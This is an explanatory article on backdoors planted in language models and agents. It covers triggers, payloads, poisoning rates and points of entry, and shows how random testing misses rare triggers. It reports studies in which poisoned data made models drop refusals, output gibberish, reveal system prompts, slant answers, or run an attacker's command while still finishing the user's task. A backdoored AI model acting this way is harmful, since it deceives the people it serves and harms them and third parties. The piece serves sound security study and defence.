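# Harms from backdoored language models: misaligned answers, slanted content and malicious code run by agents

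## What a backdoor in a language model is

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately added. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. It then does what the attacker chose in advance, called the payload. It might give a slanted answer, write insecure code or, if it has access to a computer, run a command. Most inputs do not contain the trigger, so ordinary testing will usually miss the backdoor.

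### Training stages and the agent loop

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the code that uses them to predict text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token in a sequence. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a very large corpus, much of it from the public web. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant.

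Post-training, the later stages of training, turns a pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a typical sequence. The developer trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then asks people to compare pairs of answers and trains a second model to predict which answer people prefer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. For agents, developers often add rewards for completing tasks that a program can check.

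Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It is usually the first step of post-training, but people other than the original developer do it too. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so a hospital, a hobbyist or an attacker can fine-tune a copy and publish the result.

An agent is a language model run in a loop. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, describes the loop this way. The harness, the software around the model, gives it a context cₖ, which contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far. The model returns an action aₖ, which is either a final message or a tool call, a structured output that names a tool and its arguments. The harness executes the call and gets a result oₖ, such as the contents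 of a file. It then adds the action and the result to the context, so that cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ), where ⊕ means joining end to end. The loop repeats until the model produces a final message.

In this loop, the harness executes tool calls, including any that a backdoor causes, with its own privileges, which are often the same as the user's. Much of the context is text that the user never typed or saw, so a trigger can arrive in a search result or a log file.

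### The formal definition

Syros and colleagues describe a backdoor by three components, ⟨τ, π, ρ⟩. The trigger map τ adds the trigger to an input x. The payload map π changes the proper output y to the one the attacker wants. The poisoning rate ρ is the fraction of the training set made up of these altered input-output pairs.

Planting the backdoor by data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data in order to change the model's behaviour, then works like this. Start with a clean set D of pairs (x, y) and pick a subset S with ρ|D| members. Apply both maps to every pair in the subset:

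Dₚ = {(τ(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ S}

Training on D and Dₚ together produces new weights θ′. With 10,000 clean pairs and ρ = 0.01, for instance, the attacker makes 100 poisoned pairs. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x, and θ₀ for the weights before the attack. The attack has succeeded if two conditions hold:

f(x; θ′) ≈ f(x; θ₀) (normal behaviour on clean input)

f(τ(x); θ′) = π(y) (the payload on triggered input)

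The "≈" is easier to define for an image classifier than for a chatbot. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) required the backdoored classifier to reach the user's target accuracy on images the attacker had never seen, since the user would otherwise reject it. A chatbot has no single right answer to compare against, so researchers mostly use benchmark scores. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the model without poison, so a buyer who looked only at benchmarks would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

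The trigger map has a limitation too, because it only covers triggers that involve somebody altering the input. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the trigger as a set of inputs, for example all requests that discuss a certain politician. The model produces the payload for inputs inside the set and behaves normally outside it. This more general definition also covers backdoors that an attacker makes by editing weights directly, where there is no poisoned data and ρ has no meaning.

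Poisoning rates from different studies are hard to compare because they can be percentages of different things. Yan and colleagues count examples in the fine-tuning set, so their 1% is 520 examples out of 52,000. Hu and colleagues count tokens in the pretraining corpus, so their 0.1% is 100 million tokens out of 100 billion, which is far more text than the 520 examples.

### Attack success rate and false-trigger rate

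Two numbers measure how well a backdoor meets the conditions. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears or takes effect, Pr[f(τ(x); θ′) = π(y)]. The false-trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears, Pr[f(x; θ′) = π(y)].

Suppose a tester has a backdoored coding assistant and knows the trigger. She sends 200 requests that contain it, and the payload appears in 170 answers, so the attack success rate is 170/200 = 85%. She then sends 1,000 requests without the trigger and sees the payload in 3 answers, so the false-trigger rate is 3/1,000 = 0.3%.

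That 0.3% false-trigger rate would make a backdoor with a rare trigger hard to hide. Suppose the trigger occurs in one real request out of 10,000. Among a million requests, 100 would contain it and about 85 of those would produce the payload, while the other 999,900 would produce it about 3,000 times. Nearly all the payloads would reach people the attacker wasn't targeting, and eventually one of them would complain. To stay hidden, such a backdoor needs a much lower false-trigger rate, which researchers have achieved. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues produced the payload in 0.0% of samples on a standard test set of shell requests, and in at most 0.06% on trigger-free versions of the attack prompts.

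Studies count attack success differently, so their success rates may not be directly comparable. Syros and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model emits the payload and the harness accepts it as a valid call. Hu and colleagues let the model try each prompt 32 times and count the prompt as a success if the payload appears at least once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of producing the payload, the success rate under this rule would be 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. They argue that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That seems fair for malicious commands but would be less fair for slanted answers, where the harm depends on how many people get one.

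The rate also needs to be compared with that of a model without the backdoor, because only the difference is due to the backdoor. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on open-weight models, reports that an unmodified Llama 2 chat model gave the attacker's chosen label on 54% of triggered inputs in a sentiment task, while the poisoned versions gave it on 88% to 100%.

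### Kinds of trigger

Triggers differ most importantly in who has to supply them.

| Trigger | Example | Must the attacker be present when the model is used? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | A run of characters that ordinary text almost never contains | Yes, in person, through an ally, or through text planted where the model will read it |
| Ordinary string | A company's name in a file path | No, the victim's own machine supplies it |
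| Topic | Any question about a certain politician | No, ordinary users supply it |
| Date | A mention of a particular year in the prompt | No, if the application puts the date in the context |
| Input length | A conversation above a set number of tokens | No for a threshold, usually yes for an exact length |

Rare strings are the classic trigger. They hardly ever occur by accident, but someone has to get them into the model's input. Sometimes the attacker, or a friend of the attacker, is a user of a public chatbot and can type the string. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, call this the colluding user, and *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) treats it as highly plausible for some attacks. The attacker can also put the string on a web page and wait for an agent to read it. The attacker doesn't have to be active at that moment, but does need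 control over something the model will read.

If the trigger is a string that appears in ordinary use, the attacker doesn't need to put it in the prompt. Hu and colleagues used file paths that contain a particular company's name, so an employee can set off the backdoor by asking for help with a file. The backdoor also worked on test prompts with paths that were absent from the poisoned data, so the model had learned a general pattern.

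A topic can also trigger a backdoor, without any particular word. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which depend on specific tokens, from semantic triggers, which depend on what the input is about. A semantic trigger suits an attacker who wants to influence opinion, because it reaches exactly the people interested in the subject.

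A backdoor triggered by a date can stay dormant until a chosen time. Li and colleagues describe an earlier model from the AI company Anthropic that wrote harmful code when the prompt gave a certain year. They fine-tuned four open-weight chat models with a trigger modelled on Anthropic's. The attack success rate was 5% to 13% when the payload was slanted sentiment and 45% to 93% when it was a fixed refusal.

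Input length is the strangest of the five triggers, because the text itself can be harmless. A model can detect length because the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has to encode each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and position carries information about length. Wen and colleagues tested thresholds (L(x) ≥ n), bands (n₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ n₂) and exact lengths (L(x) = n), where L(x) is the number of tokens in the input. With a threshold, an ordinary conversation can grow until it activates the backdoor, although they present this case as a proof of concept and not as a fully reliable attack. An exact length is realistic mainly for an attacker who writes the input. The researchers also combined length with a content trigger, so that the payload required both.

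Real triggers are less precise than the definition suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes backdoors as fuzzy because fragments and corrupted versions of the trigger often activate them. In some models, a single token of the trigger was enough. This makes accidental activation more likely and gives defenders a smaller space to search.

### Points of entry

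An attacker can get a backdoor into a model at several points, which differ in how much access they require.

- Web text for pretraining. The attacker publishes documents and hopes that a developer collects them. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can do only this, and who knows nothing about the model's architecture or its later training. How few documents may suffice, and whether they would reach a real corpus, are separate matters.
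- Fine-tuning data. Developers often download public datasets or pay outsiders to write examples. Yan and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who promotes a poisoned dataset, or who works as an annotator.
- Preference data. Post-training often relies on judgements from a large number of people, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, and some of those people could be malicious.
- A published checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of a model's weights. Here the attacker controls the whole training process, uploads the finished model and waits for people to adopt it. After publication, as Syros and colleagues stress, the attacker cannot choose the victim or the harness.
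- A direct edit of the weights. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describe methods that change the parameters in particular layers without retraining the whole model.

The developer could also be the attacker. Das and colleagues study this case for political bias, where a company might want to use its own model to shift public opinion. This attacker has little need to keep the poisoning rate low, because there is no data curator to deceive. Attackers who enter at an early stage, however, need a backdoor that survives any later training.

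### What a backdoor is not

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer tried to prevent. The user is the attacker, and unlike a backdoor, a jailbreak does not require anyone to have tampered with the model. Gu and colleagues made a similar distinction for image classifiers, where they regarded adversarial inputs (images with tiny changes that cause a wrong label) as bugs in non-malicious models. An attacker can also plant a backdoor that turns off a model's safeguards. Its trigger then works like a jailbreak, but only on the model the attacker altered.

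Prompt injection is easier to confuse with a backdoor, especially in agents. The attacker hides an instruction in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it. With a backdoor, the instruction is already in the weights, and the trigger may be a meaningless string or an everyday file path, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find little. The literature does not use these terms entirely consistently. Zhou and colleagues include attacks that alter only the prompt in their survey of backdoors, but on the definition above these are closer to prompt injection.

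Accidental bias is the hardest thing to distinguish from a backdoor. Models that nobody has attacked are also biased on some subjects. Before any poisoning, the model that Yan and colleagues used gave negative answers to 10% of their questions about abortion and 6% of those about the company OpenAI. A backdoor differs in that somebody intended it, but the model's outputs alone may not reveal that intention. Microsoft notes that benign failures can cause behaviour that resembles a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite a stronger result, that backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data unless one makes additional assumptions about the attack.

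Malware in a model file is a more conventional problem than a backdoor. Some file formats can contain code that runs when a user opens the model, as described in MITRE's *Embed Malware*, an entry in the US research organisation's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Malware scanners can check for such code. A backdoor contains no code, only weights that look much like any others, and it has no effect until the model produces an output. The catalogue covers changes to the weights in a separate entry, MITRE's *Poison AI Model*.

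### From classifiers to generative models

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with images. In 2017 Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a yellow Post-it note on it, while accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. When they retrained a backdoored model on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Attacks on text classifiers followed. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) used a whole sentence as the trigger, inserted at random positions, and *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) showed that published weights could carry a backdoor that emerged after the user fine-tuned them. In all of these attacks, the payload was a wrong label. Generative models gave attackers many more options, and by 2023 Yan and colleagues were steering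 the opinions a model expressed and inserting code into its programming answers. In the 2026 work on agents, the payload was a tool call instead of text.

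## Why the harm can exceed a wrong label

The harm a backdoor can cause depends on what the model can output and how that output is used. A classifier returns one label from a fixed list, while a generator can write almost any text and an agent can also take actions.

### The same backdoor in a classifier, a generator and an agent

Suppose a company uses a model to handle incoming email, and an attacker has planted a backdoor in the model. The attacker can trigger it by including a certain string in an email.

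A backdoored classifier might sort emails into urgent, routine or spam. When the attacker sends an email containing the trigger, the model returns the label the attacker chose, and the mail program files the email accordingly. The attacker has only two wrong labels to choose from. If the model labels obvious spam as urgent, anyone who opens the email can see the mistake, and a tester with the correct labels can count such errors automatically.

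If the model instead writes a short summary of each email for the staff, the payload could be a summary that omits a deadline or describes a supplier more favourably than the email does. The summary does no harm until someone reads it and acts on it. But people read summaries to avoid reading the original, so they may never notice the difference.

An agent could read the email, look up the customer's records and send a reply. The payload could then be a tool call that forwards those records to the attacker. The harness executes the call, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone. The agent also writes the reply the staff wanted, so they see a finished task.

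### How one output can serve both the user and the attacker

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) explained why generators differ from classifiers. A model that turns one text into another, for example by summarising or translating it, can produce many acceptable outputs. Two competent journalists would summarise the same article differently. An attacker can therefore make the model choose an acceptable output that also serves the attacker. The paper calls this model spinning, and the backdoor behind it a meta-backdoor.

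They define the attacker's test as a predicate, a function that returns yes or no:

t*ₘₑₜₐ : 𝒴 → {0, 1}

Here 𝒴 is the set of possible outputs, and the test t*ₘₑₜₐ(y) equals 1 if the output y gives the attacker what they want. The attacker cares about the result only when the input contains the trigger. For a backdoored classifier, the test only checks whether the label is the one the attacker chose. For a summariser meant to flatter a certain politician, the test has to measure the sentiment of a whole summary, which takes a second model.

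Write A(x) for the set of outputs the user would accept for input x, and M for the set of outputs that pass the attacker's test. A single output can satisfy both people if the sets overlap:

A(x) ∩ M ≠ ∅

Suppose an article reports that a company's profits rose by a fifth and that it dismissed 300 workers. "Profits rose by a fifth as the company streamlined its workforce" and "The company dismissed 300 workers despite rising profits" both fit the facts. Only the first is likely to pass a test for positive sentiment, but a user who wanted a one-sentence summary would probably accept either.

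This cannot work when only one output is correct (A(x) = {y₀}), however long that output is. If y₀ passes the attacker's test, a model without the backdoor would have given the same answer, so the backdoor changes nothing. If y₀ fails the test, every output that passes is wrong. This applies to a classifier with one correct label and to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's other example, a model that tags each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The tagging model's output can be long, but only one sequence of tags is correct.

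Standard accuracy measures do little to expose a slant. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. It does not measure truthfulness, and in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments the slanted summaries scored nearly as well as ordinary ones.

A(x) contains whatever the user accepts in practice, which may include outputs the user would reject on closer inspection. A programmer who only runs tests will accept any code that passes them, including code with a security hole. A more careful reviewer has a smaller A(x), which may no longer overlap with M. Readers may accept slanted text with very little checking. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that propaganda has to be plausible but need not be true, since people share links to articles they have not opened.

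The argument also doesn't apply to every payload. If a trigger makes a chatbot refuse an ordinary request, the user's task fails as obviously as it does with a wrong label. And if a trigger turns off a model's safeguards, the person who typed it usually wants that result, so the payload conflicts with what the developer wants, not the user.

Slanted text is harder to specify than a wrong label, but backdoors increased both by similar amounts in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which tested four older open-weight chat models. The backdoors raised the average attack success rate by 41 to 47 percentage points for wrong sentiment labels and by 32 to 56 points for slanted sentiment in open-ended answers. The success rates themselves were further apart, at 96% to 99% for labels and 33% to 57% for slanted answers, because unmodified models already give the attacker's label about half the time.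 Slanting was much less consistent, with success rates from 5% to 92% depending on the model and the attack.

### Adapting to the input, acting and using permissions

A backdoored classifier gives every triggered input the same label, whereas a generator can fit its payload to the input, so a spun summary of a court case will look nothing like a spun summary of a product launch. An agent could in principle do the same with actions, for example by choosing a command that suits the files it finds. Hu and colleagues did not demonstrate this, since their payload was a fixed string, and they leave open whether an attacker could plant adaptive payloads that also survive later training. They are particularly concerned about a coding agent that adds subtle flaws tailored to each program it edits. Even their fixed payload gives the attacker some flexibility, because it fetches a program from the attacker's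 server and runs it, and the attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model.

The most important difference is that a triggered agent acts, as *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out, and its actions change things outside the model. Text usually does harm through a reader, who may doubt or check it, but the harness may carry out an agent's output before anyone looks at it. Some of the damage can be undone, such as the deletion of a file that has a backup, but a leaked password can't be made secret again.

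Syros and colleagues distinguish payloads that end the user's task from payloads that run alongside it. If the agent deletes the files it was working on, it can't finish the job, and the user will probably notice at once. If the payload runs alongside the job, the agent still completes the work, and its final message need not mention anything else. Both the user and the attacker then get what they wanted, as with the slanted summary. This may even be easier to arrange than a slanted summary, which has to satisfy both people with one text. An agent can make one tool call for the user and another for the attacker, so the attack can still work when the user's task has only one right answer.

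An agent's permissions limit how much damage a backdoor can do. Syros and colleagues argue that the risk in a chat is limited to the text the model can write, while an agent can do whatever its privileges allow. An agent that can read one folder and has no network connection cannot send the contents to anyone. An agent that runs under a developer's own account may be able to reach source code, saved passwords and every server those passwords open. Two companies that download the same backdoored model can therefore face very different losses, depending on how much access each gives its agent.

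### Expected harm

A simple formula puts these factors together:

expected harm = N × p × s × L

N is the number of uses, p is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, s is the attack success rate per triggered use, and L is the average loss per success. With a million uses, a trigger in 1 input out of 100,000, and a 90% success rate, the trigger appears in 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 inputs, and the payload succeeds in 10 × 0.9 = 9 of them.

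A model that sorts email would misfile 9 emails, while an agent that can run programs could compromise 9 computers. Suppose a misfiled email wastes $5 of somebody's time and a compromised computer costs $10,000 to investigate and rebuild. The expected harm is $45 for the classifier and $90,000 for the agent. These prices are invented, but the ratio between them would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 for the two harms to be equal. The difference comes entirely from L, since N, p and s are the same in both cases.

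The harm from each compromised computer can differ greatly from the average. Most might each lose their user a day's work, while one that belongs to a system administrator could expose a whole company. Triggered uses can also cluster. If the trigger is a company's name in a file path, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, all ten triggered uses, and so all nine successful attacks, could happen at that company.

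The success rate must be for a single use, not the 32-attempt rate that Hu and colleagues mainly report. For their largest model and the file-path trigger, the single-use rate was 50.9% and the 32-attempt rate was 92.7%, so ten triggered uses would give about five successes. For a rare string planted in text that the agent reads, the rates were 1.8% and 10.5%, so at the same p an attacker would need more than five million uses to expect one success.

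The attacker also influences p by choosing the trigger. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in 1 question out of 1,000, a 50% success rate would give 500 slanted answers per million uses. Each slanted answer probably does far less harm than a compromised computer, but there are many more of them. The formula leaves out payloads that appear without the trigger, which add to the harm but also to the risk of discovery.

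### The chance that random testing meets the trigger

If a tester draws n inputs at random from ordinary use, the probability that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 inputs, a tester who randomly samples 10,000 inputs has a 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% chance of including it. The chance of seeing the payload is about 8.6%, because the payload appears in only 90% of triggered cases. The tester would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger. These figures assume that the trigger occurs in ordinary use. If it is a string that only the attacker would type, random sampling will almost never find it.

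The tester also has to recognise the payload. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes about 100 ordinary errors in 10,000 tests, so one more caused by a backdoor would not stand out. A slanted summary may not look like an error at all. A tool call that sends data to an unknown server is much easier to notice, if the test records tool calls and somebody reads them. The most damaging payloads may therefore be among the easiest to recognise once they appear.

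Classifiers have the same sampling problem. Gu and colleagues warned about it in image classifiers in 2017. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, gave the same warning about language models that developers use as classifiers, for example to moderate content or route requests.

Generated text can also help the defender. Liu and Zou had the classifier generate a short explanation with each label, then flagged inputs whose explanations had unusually little connection to them. This worked better against common attacks than the other detectors they tested, but an attacker could sometimes evade it by also training the model to give convincing explanations.

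Developers have the same problem with rare failures that nobody planted. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model and has a new model write the next reply. They note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. The same formula puts the chance at about 9.5%. They suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to cause failures, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. To do this for a backdoor, the tester would need some idea of what the trigger looks like.

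*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting failures that are too rare to observe. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then uses the highest of these probabilities to extrapolate to a much larger number of queries. Its forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested. The method would probably fail for a backdoor with a precise trigger, because queries without the trigger would not show how the model behaves when it is present.

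### Where labels are dangerous and text is harmless

Some wrong labels can do much more harm than a misfiled email. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, planted backdoors in models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. The models use 17 clinical variables, such as blood pressure, from the first 48 hours and predict either death or survival. With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate for one type of model was 98%. An attacker could make the model predict survival for a patient in danger, and the researchers warn that the resulting delay in treatment could lead to deaths. One such wrong prediction could easily be worse than a compromised computer. However, the experiment used a public dataset of past patients, and in a hospital the staff would also be observing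 the patient directly.

This example also weakens the claim that a wrong label is easy to check. Only one label is correct, but nobody knows which until the patient recovers or dies.

Gu and colleagues noted that their backdoored street-sign classifier, which misread more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker, could make a self-driving car drive through an intersection without stopping. They called their backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier "hardly a serious threat". Both backdoors produced a wrong label from a short list, so the difference in harm comes from what the label controls. When the label controls a car's brakes, the classifier is much like an agent that can take only one action.

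Content moderation can let abuse through or wrongly accuse users. The attack in *Meme Trojan* (2024) makes a detector of hateful memes classify them as harmless when they contain the trigger. False accusations can be very hard on individuals. BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes Instagram users whose accounts Meta suspended after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. One of them, a former teacher, was afraid the police would come to his door. Other users who lost their accounts over various alleged breaches told the BBC they had lost businesses and treasured photos. Nothing in these cases points to a backdoor, and Meta denied a wider problem on Instagram. But an attacker who could cause such labels on purpose could seriously harm a chosen person.

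A backdoored model does little harm if it writes slanted summaries for an archive nobody opens. Even an agent can do little damage on a disposable virtual machine with no network connection and only copies of files. But if the owner later gives the agent access to a real mailbox, the backdoor becomes more dangerous without any further work by the attacker.

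## Switching off refusals, denying service and disclosing hidden instructions

The simplest payloads switch one behaviour of a language model on or off. A trigger can stop the model from refusing harmful requests, make it refuse or write gibberish when it should help, or make it repeat instructions that the company running the service meant to keep private. The rest of its behaviour stays much the same, whereas some other backdoors change a model's character broadly.

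### A general key made from poisoned preferences

Dishonest annotators can give a model a trigger that unlocks harmful answers on any subject, as Rando and Tramèr showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). The attack exploits the usual stages of post-training:

1. The developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations.
2. Annotators pick the better of two answers, for instance the less harmful.
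3. A reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score r(p, x), where p is the prompt and x the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of stage 1.

Stage 3 treats the gap between two scores as a prediction of the annotator's choice:

Pr(annotator prefers x₁ to x₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(p, x₂) − r(p, x₁)))

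If the answers score 2 and 0, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data more probable, regardless of who made those choices.

The attackers work as annotators in stage 2. They write harmful prompts that contain the trigger and choose the more harmful answer. If this works, the reward model ranks answers correctly on ordinary prompts and backwards on triggered ones:

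r(p, x_safe) > r(p, x_harmful)

r(τ(p), x_safe) < r(τ(p), x_harmful)

Stage 4 rewards the assistant for refusing a harmful request and for answering the same request when it contains the trigger. Anyone who knows the trigger gets the answer they asked for. The harm falls on third parties, such as the target of a scam the model helped to write, and on the operator whose service produced it.

### How much poison it took

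Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public set of about 42,500 preference judgements, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning just 0.5% of the judgements (212 conversations) cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73.3% to 42.5%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time. With 4% poisoned, its accuracy was about 30%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, which would not have raised suspicion.

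The final assistant was harder to corrupt. The general key appeared only at a poisoning rate of 5%, or roughly 2,100 conversations. A rate of 3% was enough if all the poisoned conversations concerned one topic, but that backdoor barely worked on other topics. It was also enough, with a weaker effect, if reinforcement learning went over the data twice. One reason for the gap between the two models is that the attackers lose control after stage 3. They cannot write the assistant's answers, so it has to produce harmful ones by itself before training can reward them. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, even though their experiment assumed that nobody checked the annotators' work and that the developer reused the same prompts in stages 3 and 4.

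Later attacks needed less poisoned data. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Randomly chosen poisoned examples still had to make up 4% to 5% of the data. When the researchers picked the most influential examples instead, 0.5% made a Llama 2 model about as harmful as 4% of random ones did, as rated by GPT-4. But picking them required a copy of the model already trained on the clean data, which an ordinary annotator would not have, and the best examples differed from model to model.

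Reinforcement learning without human judgements is vulnerable too. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, attacked training in which a program checks the model's answers to maths, science or coding problems and rewards the correct ones. They added 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training set. Five open-weight models then gave harmful answers to between 60.5% and 76.3% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% for the same models trained without the poisoned prompts.

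The percentage of poisoned data may also be the wrong measure of how hard an attack is. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Rando and Tramèr had drawn the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning, because two passes over data that was 3% poisoned worked less well than one pass over data that was 5% poisoned, even though the two passes showed the model more poisoned prompts. So it is unclear whether 2,100 bad conversations would be enough in a preference dataset many times larger.

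The two studies also disagree about what makes a trigger work on new subjects. Rando and Tramèr found that fine-tuning on example answers did not produce such a trigger, and they attributed the generalisation to reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues used only fine-tuning, yet their models answered harmful questions that were not in the training data. Their models had already been trained as assistants before this fine-tuning, which may explain the difference.

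### Pretraining poison after clean post-training

An attacker who can only publish text on the web has to plant the backdoor in pretraining and hope that it survives the developer's later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2025) tested such attacks on models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained it on clean data, first with example answers and then with DPO. They tried four attack goals, each in separate models. Hu and colleagues point out that all four concern what a chatbot writes, not what an agent does.

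| Aim | Trigger string? | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Survived, with gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Disclosure of context | Yes | Survived, most clearly in larger models |
| Jailbreaking | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Altered beliefs | No | Survived, as a consistent bias towards the attacker's answer |

Denial of service was the easiest attack. It still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens (one million) were poisoned, and without the trigger the models wrote as coherently as clean ones. When the trigger appears, the user gets no usable answer and the operator's service fails. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers might want this, since a trigger on their web pages would stop a chatbot from using articles it had retrieved.

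Souly and colleagues planted a similar backdoor with 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough. Souly and colleagues measured the effect in pretrained models and did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. The evidence that such backdoors survive it comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used more poisoned data and smaller models.

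Zhang and colleagues tested disclosure by measuring how much of a prompt the model repeated when triggered, taking the best of up to ten attempts. They compared this with a handwritten prompt designed to extract the same text from a clean model. The backdoor did worse than the handwritten prompt in the smallest model and better in larger ones. The text to be copied was an ordinary instruction in the user's own message, so the experiment showed that a trigger can make a model repeat text, but not that it can make a model reveal a secret. Wen and colleagues used input length as the trigger and got a model to reveal its current system prompt, which contains the operator's hidden instructions.

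Disclosure mainly hurts operators, who may regard their instructions as a trade secret, and anyone whose personal data is in the context. The model repeats the text to whoever receives the reply, so an attacker who isn't the user needs another way to get it.

Jailbreaking failed because the poisoned models never properly learned to give harmful answers, even before safety training. When triggered, they tended to produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that answering a harmful question coherently takes more poisoned data than writing gibberish or copying a prompt. Their models were also weak because they received only 5% of a full training run. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained version. A stronger model might learn the behaviour from the same amount of poisoned data, so this failure offers little reassurance.

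The altered beliefs covered 50 product comparisons, such as which of two companies makes better printers, and 50 factual comparisons, for which the attacker's answer was always wrong. After poisoning, the models more often gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative, including on questions they had not seen in training. The researchers don't call this a backdoor, because it needs no secret string and affects every user who asks for the comparison, but it is close to a backdoor triggered by a topic. It harms users who get bad advice and the company whose product the model disparages.

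### Comparing payloads across models

The benchmark by Li and colleagues allows forced refusals to be compared with jailbreaking on the same models. The figures below are averages over five ways of poisoning the fine-tuning data. The trigger was present for all figures except those in the last column.

| Model | Refuses harmless requests: unmodified | Refuses harmless requests: backdoored | Answers harmful requests: unmodified | Answers harmful requests: backdoored | Answers harmful requests: backdoored, no trigger |
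|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 84% | 26% | 84% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 90% | 16% | 90% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 82% | 32% | 84% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 85% | 83% | 89% | 58% |

The two payloads had similar average success rates, but jailbreaking was more consistent. It succeeded 79% to 96% of the time across all combinations of model and attack, while forced refusal ranged from 45% to 99%. Forced refusal is a form of denial of service, so it harms the same people as other denial-of-service attacks.

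Unmodified models almost never gave the attacker's refusal, so the refusal figures are easier to interpret than the jailbreaking figures. After the jailbreaking attack, Mistral answered 89% of harmful requests and Llama 2 13B answered 90%, but the unmodified Mistral already answered 83%. The attack added about 74 harmful answers per 100 requests for Llama 2 13B and about 6 for Mistral.

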